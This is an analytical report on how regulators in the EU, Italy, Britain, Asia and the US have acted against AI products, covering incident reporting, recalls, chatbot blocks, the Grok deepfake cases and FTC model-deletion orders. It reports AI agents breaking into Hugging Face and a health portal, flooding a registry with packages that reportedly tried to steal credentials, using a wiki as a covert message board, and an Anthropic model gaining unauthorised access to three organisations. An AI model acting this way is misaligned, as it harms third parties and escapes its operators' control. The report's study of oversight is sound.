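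Neither document binds a court. The best argument for the wider reading is that the AI Office can't investigate dangers it doesn't know about, and EU courts consider a law's purpose. A developer facing a fine could reasonably object that legislators defined the term and that the Commission can't widen it through guidance. Amending the Act would be the surest way to meet that objection.

Four incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much depends on the definition.

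| Incident in 2026 | What the agents did | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages | No |
| Australian government health portal, June | Breached the portal | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into the company's infrastructure | Yes |
| German-language wiki, confirmed by OpenAI in September | Used the site as a message board | Accounts conflict |

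On the wiki, KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) says the Commission confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI did not file one.

The RubyGems case is more worrying because independent researchers, not OpenAI, made it public four months later. According to LawAI's article, some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report narrowly. Or OpenAI may not have realised at first what its agents had done.

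#### Models that are still in testing

Another dispute is whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission nevertheless says developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply during testing.

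An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement was enough to require a report, which then had to cover the internal model too. If a future attack involves only internal models, the developer may have no clear duty to report it. That is a serious gap, because developers may weaken a model's safeguards to test its hacking skills.

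The think tank GovAI wants mandatory incident reports to cover internal use and near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, so the AI Office may have to rely on the developer's own account. GovAI and LawAI suggest protecting developers from some penalties if they report promptly, as aviation regulators do. This would probably lead to more reports, but it could spare a careless developer a deserved fine.

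### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, known as "technical compliance dialogues", which it began holding in 2025. The European Commission calls them its first tool of choice. The office may use its formal powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion.

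The office sent its first formal demands for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that not every developer had received a demand because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

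The Commission took a harder line on 11 September, the day researchers published the RubyGems findings, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The demands concerned the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the EU AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

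More than two months passed between the Hugging Face attack and the announcement of these demands. California's DMV took less than a week to restrict Waymo's freeway driving, but its case was much simpler because it involved a licensed company and a fault on public roads.

A shortage of staff may also slow the office down. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the office has the legal powers it needs but not enough resources or political backing.

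Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. This would give officials a closer view, but Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that access is only a first step. Developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and no rule requires them to disclose these decisions as their own choices.

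### Recalling a model that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from the EU by blocking European customers. Published weights are even harder to recall than the installed copies of Corrin, the medical-line system, because anyone who downloads them can alter them or pass them on. Milder measures are also harder to apply to published weights. A developer can add a filter to a model it hosts, but people running their own copies can ignore the update.

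EU law gives little guidance on what a developer must do to recall a model that people have already downloaded. It defines "recall" only for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to" return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable them. If courts apply the same idea to models, a developer might comply by making a serious effort, even if most copies survive. It could delete its download page, ask hosting sites to do the same and warn its known customers. National authorities could then pursue companies that sell unsafe products built on the model.

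The benefit of recalling a downloaded model would depend on whether the harm comes from a fault in the model or from users who misuse it. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 9,500 delete it after a recall. If the model recommends dangerous doses of medicine and all the users were equally at risk, the recall prevents about 95 per cent of the future harm. If the danger is that 20 of the users want to write malware, the recall may prevent almost none, because those users are the least likely to delete their copies.

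Even a successful recall covers only the EU market, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from testing the internal model that attacked Hugging Face. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares's article that a developer can also shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggests that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. That would address the danger from tests like OpenAI's more directly than a recall would.

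For downloadable models, the best time to intervene is before release. A developer could, for instance, offer its model only through its own servers for six months, then publish the weights if testers found no serious problem. If the developer committed to this during a structured dialogue, the Commission could make the commitment binding. Without the developer's agreement, the Commission would have to rely on its disputed powers over unreleased models.

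## Italy's orders against ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek

Before any of the AI Act's bans took effect, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to order three chatbot companies to stop handling Italians' data. ChatGPT and Replika, an app that simulates a friend or partner, both shut down in Italy in early 2023, and the Garante let them return within months. It issued its order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after DeepSeek's makers claimed that EU law did not apply to them.

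### How a privacy law can stop a chatbot

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every national privacy authority powers ranging from warnings to fines. Article 58(2)(f) lets an authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. Processing means almost anything a company does with information about a person, including collecting and storing it. A chatbot can't answer people without processing their account details and whatever they type, so an order to stop processing Italian users' data effectively shuts the service down in Italy, although the company can keep running it everywhere else.

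The Garante's four-member panel normally makes these decisions. In an urgent case its president can act alone, but the order loses effect unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. An order applies as soon as the company receives it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), its order against Replika, gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. A company can challenge an order in court within 30 days, or 60 if it is based abroad. Defying an order can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is also a crime punishable by three months to two years in prison, according to Sakimura's annotated translation of the ChatGPT order.

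Under a rule called the one-stop shop, a company with a main base in one EU country deals mostly with that country's authority, even when a case affects people across the EU. A company without an EU base answers to each national authority separately. Neither OpenAI nor Replika's maker had a recognised EU base in early 2023, so the Garante could act without consulting anyone.

### Replika

The San Francisco company Luka marketed Replika as a virtual companion that could calm users' anxiety and help them look for love. In early 2023 journalists reported tests in which the app gave children highly unsuitable replies, and reviewers in the app stores complained about sexual content. The Garante found that Replika asked only for a name, an email address and a gender at sign-up, and did not block users who said they were underage.

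On 2 February 2023 the president ordered Luka to stop processing the data of everyone in Italy, including adults, partly because Luka had no way to tell them from children. One legal ground was that children in Italy can't enter into a contract for a service like this, so Luka could not rely on a contract to justify using their data.

Luka blocked the app and website in Italy and asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the order. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend it, subject to conditions. By 28 July Luka had to introduce a clearer privacy notice, an age check, a waiting period to stop rejected children from immediately trying another birth date, and an easy way for users to see, correct or delete their data. It also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and letting users flag inappropriate replies. Luka reported on 14 July that it had done everything required.

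The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) found that some of the fixes had failed. Children who had lied about their age when signing up could later enter their real birth date and keep their accounts. The 24-hour waiting period did not work in a browser's private mode. Replika asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18. These findings came 21 months after Luka's assurances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, checks repairs to a troubled reactor before letting it restart.

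The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and fined it €5 million for its failings as of February 2023. It also opened an investigation into how Luka had trained the model, according to its May 2025 press release, *AI*. Luka challenged the decision in court.

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline

ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details on 20 March 2023, as AGI (2023) reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT*. Ten days later the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy in response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

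Most of the grounds for the order had little to do with the leak. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, describes concerns about the use of personal data to train the model, false statements about people and the lack of an age check. The president issued the order alone, as with Replika. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a message quoted by Benedetto (2023), objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent to wait for the full panel. His objection has some force, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and most of these problems were not new. The panel ratified the order on 8 April.

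OpenAI moved faster than Luka. It offered to meet the Garante on 3 April and held a video call with the panel two days later. By 11 April it had a list of nine conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. It had to meet seven of them by the end of the month:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
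- let those people object to this use;
- let people correct false information about them or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased;
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up or returned;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead;
- let users object to training if it chose legitimate interest;
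- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

OpenAI could meet the other two conditions after the relaunch. It had to run an information campaign across Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites by 15 May, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

The order was suspended as soon as OpenAI met the first seven conditions. OpenAI did not have to pass an inspection first, though the Garante could step in again if the changes were inadequate. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form for people in the EU to opt out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. None of the conditions required OpenAI to make the model's answers more accurate in general or to test the model for dangerous abilities.

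The short block worked partly because it pressed OpenAI to negotiate quickly. A lawsuit would have been less useful to the company than negotiating, since the block lasted only about half of the 60 days allowed for filing one.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

The fine took much longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak to the regulator, identify a legal basis before training its models, give people enough information or check their ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out the 2023 information campaign as required, and ordered the company to run a new one for six months.

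OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court cancelled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction.

On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its case, Ireland's data protection authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that recognition, and it sent Ireland only its files on continuing ones. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the entire case should have moved to Ireland, because jurisdiction is not settled until an authority makes its final decision. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine each violation in detail just to work out which authority could judge it.

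The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress, in an article covered by PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It also did not rule on the 2023 block. But under its reasoning, companies from outside the EU can move a case they dislike by setting up a real base in another member country before the investigation ends. Luka had tried something similar by claiming a Dutch base, but the Garante rejected the claim because Luka gave no company name or supporting documents.

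### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became popular in Europe in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China (Garante, *IA*, press release). Two days later the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and issued its order the same day.

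The order against DeepSeek was harsher than the other two. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive" limitation instead of a provisional one, although the Garante could still change it after investigating. DeepSeek denied that it was subject to the law, which left the Garante little to negotiate about.

| Chatbot | Company's response | Did the service return? | Fine |
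|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Blocked Italian users, then negotiated for months | The Garante agreed to a conditional return in June 2023 | €5 million, challenged in court |
| ChatGPT | Blocked Italian users and offered talks within days | Yes, on 28 April 2023 | €15 million, cancelled in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Denied that EU law applied | No decision lifting the order is publicly known | None publicly known |

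The DeepSeek case shows the main weakness of this power, which is that the Garante addresses its order to the company. If the company ignores the order, somebody else, such as an app store or an internet provider, has to cut off access. Prison sentences and fines are also weaker threats to a company with no staff or assets in Europe. The order covers only DeepSeek's own service, not the copies of its published models that other people run.

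### What the ChatGPT block cost

The ChatGPT block gave economists a rare chance to measure what happens when a country suddenly loses a chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published the first estimate while the block was still in force. They studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing Italians with Austrians and French people:

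effect = (change in Italy) − (change in the other countries).

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes influences that the countries share, such as the approach of Easter.

Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a piece of software on a given day fell by roughly half in the first two working days of the ban, down 1.2 percentage points from the usual 2.4 per cent or so. The effect then disappeared. This result is the source of the claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output, and it is thin evidence. Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no clear change, nor did any of the four measures for users who listed no organisation. With eight comparisons, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look statistically significant by luck, if they are independent.

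A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant change in overall output, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their code. These less experienced users may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes or been distracted by it, but the data can't show which.

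Both papers also found that people looked for ways around the block. Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on the first working day, on a scale where 100 is the peak. Over the working week they averaged about 21 points above the level expected without the block. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by 9 to 10 per cent. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone got through, and the economists had no daily figures on VPN use. Still, ChatGPT was clearly easy to reach with a little effort. Many employers ban VPNs on work computers, so the block may have been more effective in offices than at home.

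A week is also too short to show what losing a tool does to a long project. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed contributions, by 6.4 per cent. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages. Contrary to the other study, it found that ChatGPT raised the productivity of less experienced programmers most. More experienced programmers benefited more in other ways, by learning new languages faster and by reviewing and discussing other people's code more.

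I would put more weight on the 6.4 per cent figure than on the 50 per cent one, because it comes from many more people and covers the whole block. But a longer study also leaves more time for unrelated differences between countries to affect the result. Public GitHub activity leaves out most work, including code that companies keep private. GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, stayed available in Italy, which probably reduced the block's effect. A similar block today could be much more disruptive because people rely on chatbots for many more tasks.

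These studies measure only the orders' harms, so they can't show whether either order was worth it. None estimates how many children the Replika order protected from sexual messages, or how much personal data the ChatGPT order kept from OpenAI. The evasion figures suggest that the benefits depend on who is at risk. An adult who wants ChatGPT's help with code has a strong reason to install a VPN, but a block on Replika might still keep out a twelve-year-old who is only curious.

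### Is privacy law the wrong tool?

Privacy law addresses only some of the dangers of AI. The Garante could make OpenAI explain its training and offer opt-outs, but ChatGPT could still give bad medical advice or help a hacker after OpenAI complied. Blocking ChatGPT in Italy stops OpenAI from collecting Italian users' new conversations, but it does not remove anything from a model already trained on old ones. Chatbots also process so much personal data that a regulator can nearly always find some fault in how they do it. An authority worried about something else may be tempted to use a defective privacy notice as an excuse to act.

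The best defence of the orders is that the Garante had no other legal tool available. In March 2023 the AI Act was still a draft, and even now its ordinary procedure for a risky system can take months to produce a national ban. The Garante acted against ChatGPT ten days after its data leak, and against DeepSeek two days after first sending it questions. The ChatGPT intervention also improved people's control over their data. The Garante (2024) credits it with more transparency and rights for users, and notes that European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

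Replika is the strongest case for using privacy law. The danger was that children could use an app meant for adults, and the legal fault was much the same, so correcting the fault would largely remove the danger. The two overlapped less in ChatGPT's case. Blocking it for a few weeks was a reasonable way to force changes to notices and opt-outs, but it would have been a poor way to deal with a dangerous model.

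The Garante also has less freedom to act alone now that OpenAI has a base in Ireland, because Italy would normally have to leave a new case about ChatGPT to the Irish regulator. Article 66 of the GDPR makes an exception when people's rights need urgent protection, which the Rome court acknowledged. Italy could use this exception to block ChatGPT again, but for no more than three months.

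## How several countries responded to Grok's sexualised images

Italy acted alone when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but in January 2026 governments on three continents responded to the chatbot Grok within a few weeks of each other. Grok would undress people in photographs when users of the social network X asked it to. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, but both were allowing it again by 1 February. Britain and the European Union opened investigations, which they had not finished by early December.

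### What Grok was producing

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, developed Grok and owned X. People could use Grok as a separate service or through its account on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users gave Grok pictures of real women and children and told it to put them in bikinis or explicit poses.

Published estimates of how many images Grok made count different things. Grok made about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to an analysis cited in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). California's attorney general cited a count of more than 10,000 images of people in little clothing made between Christmas and New Year, as reported in California Insider's *California AG Sends Cease-and-Desist Letter to Musk’s xAI Over Nonconsensual Explicit Images*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services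 Act* (2026), by the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle, cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The first two counts may include lawful pictures, such as those of adults who had consented.

There were far too many images to remove one by one. If a moderator spent a minute on each image, X would have needed about 112 moderators on duty at all times to keep up with 6,700 images an hour. Grok's own safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

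| Authority | First formal public step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Conditional return since 1 February |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation, 12 January | No provisional decision announced |
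| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, week of 12 January | No penalty publicly known |
| 35 US attorneys general | Sent a joint letter, 23 January | No joint penalty publicly known |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation, 26 January | Undecided |
| Britain's privacy regulator | Opened an investigation, 3 February | No finding publicly known |

### The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

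Indonesia's ministry did not need a court order to block Grok. According to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*, it relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation covering private online services and asked X to explain the misuse. The state news agency ANTARA reported that the minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity.

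Before temporarily banning Grok, the Malaysian regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. X's replies mostly described how users could report bad images, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). The MCMC decided that reporting did not address the risks in Grok's design. A woman can report a picture of herself only after Grok has made it, and by then other people may have copied it.

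The MCMC said the block would last until X and xAI had effective safeguards. It met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted the block two days later, after X confirmed that the safeguards were in place. The MCMC called this an "initial confirmation" and promised to keep monitoring, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* reported that the MCMC had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, but no outcome is publicly known.

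Indonesia allowed Grok to reopen after X promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards, limit some features, tighten internal policies and set up a procedure for handling incidents. Officials said they would keep checking whether X had done so and would block Grok again if it had not, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

Neither government announced a test that Grok had to pass. Both relied largely on X's assurances when they restored access, as Italy had done with Replika. The blocks also covered the whole chatbot, though the problem was how people used its image tools, and anyone with a VPN could probably get round them.

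### Ofcom's steps in Britain

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it and remove it quickly. On Monday 5 January Ofcom gave X until that Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X answered on time, and the following Monday Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which it called a matter of the highest priority (Ofcom, 2026).

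A week later Ofcom began sending X legally binding demands for information. A company that ignores one can expect a fine. In September 2026, for example, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering an information demand (Ofcom, 2026).

Ofcom's next step would be a provisional decision, which it can issue if it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law. It must set out its evidence and let X reply before making a final decision. In that final decision, Ofcom can require X to correct its failings or repair the harm, and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

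By mid-October, nine months into the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. It had dropped the part about protecting children from pornography without making a finding, and was investigating only illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended this caution in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), telling MPs that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until it investigated. He also said that two Ofcom lawyers were in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. A rushed decision might not survive a challenge from companies with that many lawyers, and Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI shows how a regulator can lose an entire case over procedure. But Ofcom could more easily take its time deciding who was to blame if it could quickly stop the harm in the meantime.

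### Cutting off payments, advertising and access

Ofcom's most severe power is to ask a court for "business disruption measures", which are orders to the companies that a platform depends on. The court can require payment providers to stop serving the platform, advertisers to withdraw from it, or internet providers to block it in Britain. Under the Act, the court can order a block only if the lesser measures have failed or would probably not be enough.

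These orders can work even against a platform that rejects the regulator's authority, as DeepSeek did in Italy, because a British broadband company can't ignore a British court. Fines alone have worked poorly against platforms based abroad. Ofcom's head of online safety told a House of Lords committee that by October the regulator had issued 31 fines worth more than £7 million and had collected £135,000 (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay because they usually have British assets.

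But the court route is slow. Ofcom has to show that the platform is still breaking its duties, and the court has to find that an order is proportionate to preventing significant harm. For an interim order, Ofcom must show that a breach is likely and that the danger is too serious to wait for the investigation to end. Griffiths says this takes about as much evidence as a full order. Once X announced restrictions in mid-January, Ofcom would also have had to show that those restrictions were not working.

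Griffiths suggested several changes to the law:

- orders against services that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again;
- orders against companies that have not paid a fine;
- interim orders based on grounds to suspect a breach, in urgent cases;
- orders that Ofcom can extend to copies of a banned site without returning to court;
- a power for Ofcom itself to require urgent temporary action from a platform.

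A narrow, temporary restriction would probably have been the most useful option in January. Ofcom could have told X to stop Grok editing photos of real people for a month and left everything else running. A block on X would have stopped millions of people who had never made such a picture from using the site, and Ofcom cites freedom of expression as one reason it seeks blocks only rarely. California's freeway ban on Waymo was a similarly narrow restriction.

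#### The version of Grok outside Ofcom's reach

The Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. If a man asks Grok's account on X for a fake nude picture of a colleague and the picture appears on X, Ofcom can examine how X handled the risk. If he makes the same picture in Grok's standalone service and keeps it to himself, the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply. A service that produces pornography must still check users' ages.

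Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok for creating illegal images. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could look at both versions and opened an investigation into X and xAI over their use of personal data. Creating or requesting such images also became a crime in Britain on 6 February, which made users liable but gave Ofcom no new power over xAI.

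### The European Commission and interim measures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The European Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, and whether X sent a risk report before adding Grok features that greatly changed those risks, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026).

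The evidence against X looks strong on paper. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The main legal question is whether X had to assess Grok at all, since X might argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle studied the three ways people can use Grok and concluded that each is part of X or closely enough related that X should have assessed it.

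The Commission already has the kind of temporary power that Ofcom lacks. Under Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, it can order interim measures if there appears at first sight to be a breach and the matter is urgent because users could suffer serious damage. The order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. For example, the Commission could have required X to switch off image editing during the investigation. No interim measures in the Grok case are publicly known. xAI had restricted image editing 12 days before the Commission opened the case on 26 January, which made urgency harder to prove.

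If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Once it has used up its other powers, it can ask the regulator in X's home country, Ireland, to seek a court order restricting access to the platform. The court can restrict access for four weeks at a time, and only over a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

Politics may also slow the case. Vergnolle says the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the law less. X has cooperated in another case under the same Act, and in July the Commission approved the company's plan for correcting violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

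### American state authorities

On 16 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the images. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says they violate criminal and civil law. Bonta gave the company five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. A cease and desist letter is a warning, though some news reports called this one an order. To force xAI to act, Bonta would have to sue and persuade a judge. The letter that 35 attorneys general sent a week later was also a non-binding demand.

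Private lawsuits may cost xAI more than any regulator has so far. In November several people were suing over naked images that they say Grok made from childhood photos of them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had told investors that legal risks connected with Grok could exceed €460 million (Clubic, 2026, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*).

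### Who got Grok to change?

Several regulators could claim some credit for xAI's changes, but the dates support some claims better than others.

| Date | What regulators had just done | What xAI or X did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Malaysia's first notice; Ofcom's questions | Limited image generation to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; Ofcom's investigation | Limited image editing for all users |
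| 16 to 26 January | California's letter; the joint letter; the Commission's investigation | No new restriction publicly tied to these steps |
| 21 to 23 January | Malaysia's meeting with X | Confirmed additional safeguards |
| By 1 February | Indonesia's continuing block | Promised further safeguards in writing |
| By 14 October | Ofcom's questions about age checks | Closed a gap in the age checks |

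xAI made its first change two days before any country blocked Grok, according to Nangoy (2026) in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. The change was weak, since subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in images. The stronger restriction followed on 14 January, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*. California's letter and the Commission's investigation came later, so they could have prompted this restriction only if xAI expected them. The two blocks and Ofcom's investigation came in the four days before it, along with a great deal of bad publicity, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

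Malaysia can more plausibly be credited with the assurances X gave on 23 January, because X had to satisfy the MCMC before access to Grok was restored. But the MCMC did not publish a list of the new safeguards, and some may have been restrictions xAI had already announced.

While investigating X, Ofcom discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornographic posts. It raised this with X, which changed its systems immediately. This is the clearest case of a regulator causing a change, though the problem had little to do with Grok.

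Cheshire told MPs that X "has changed", but Grok's safeguards still failed in some cases. In June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting round the restrictions, according to Clubic. Some of these images may have dated from before January. Stronger evidence comes from Reuters, which found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Indonesia had threatened to block Grok again if X broke its promises, but no second block is publicly known.

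## US orders to delete AI models and stop using facial recognition

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy AI models and has banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, only blocked the chatbot Grok, which left it intact, so they could let it return. The FTC acted through settlements under laws that don't mention AI. The settlements took years, and in the main cases the company had already stopped the practice. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled one of its AI bans.

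### A law against unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A photo app company that promises to delete people's pictures and then keeps them is acting deceptively. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

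The FTC's commissioners vote to bring a case if they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. The company often settles without admitting that it broke the law, by accepting a consent order that usually lasts 20 years. It also gives up its right to challenge the order in court, so a judge may never test the evidence.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, although a company that breaks an order can face penalties. In a 2021 letter, the FTC urged Congress to let it fine first offenders. Ordering a company to delete a model is one way to impose a serious consequence without that power.

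The FTC routinely makes companies give up money they earned through deceptive marketing. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, also argued that a company that misuses people's data should likewise lose the algorithms it built with that data (quoted in Weil, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021).

A suspension would leave the company with those algorithms, so it could resume using them as soon as the suspension ended. After a deletion, it has to train a replacement on data it is allowed to use, though it keeps its engineers, its code and whatever it earned from the old model.

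### Everalbum

According to *FTC Sanctions WW International for exploiting children's personal data*, the FTC had already used this sanction against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. In the 2021 Everalbum case, the FTC applied it to facial recognition.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition automatically, with no way to turn it off, for mobile users outside three US states and the European Union. It also allegedly kept photos indefinitely after people deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The company used customers' photos to develop face recognition models.

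The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company separate deadlines for deleting the photos, the models and the "face embeddings", which are lists of numbers that describe a face so that software can compare it with others.

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline | Could it keep the material with users' consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days | No |
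| Face embeddings | 90 days | Yes, for each person who expressly agreed in time |
| Models and algorithms developed even partly with Ever users' biometric data, which includes photos of them | 90 days | No |

A company can delete one person's embedding without deleting anyone else's, but it can't easily remove what a model learned from one person's photos, because training combines what it learns from all the photos in the same set of numbers. The order therefore required Everalbum to delete the whole model even if only some of the training photos came from Ever.

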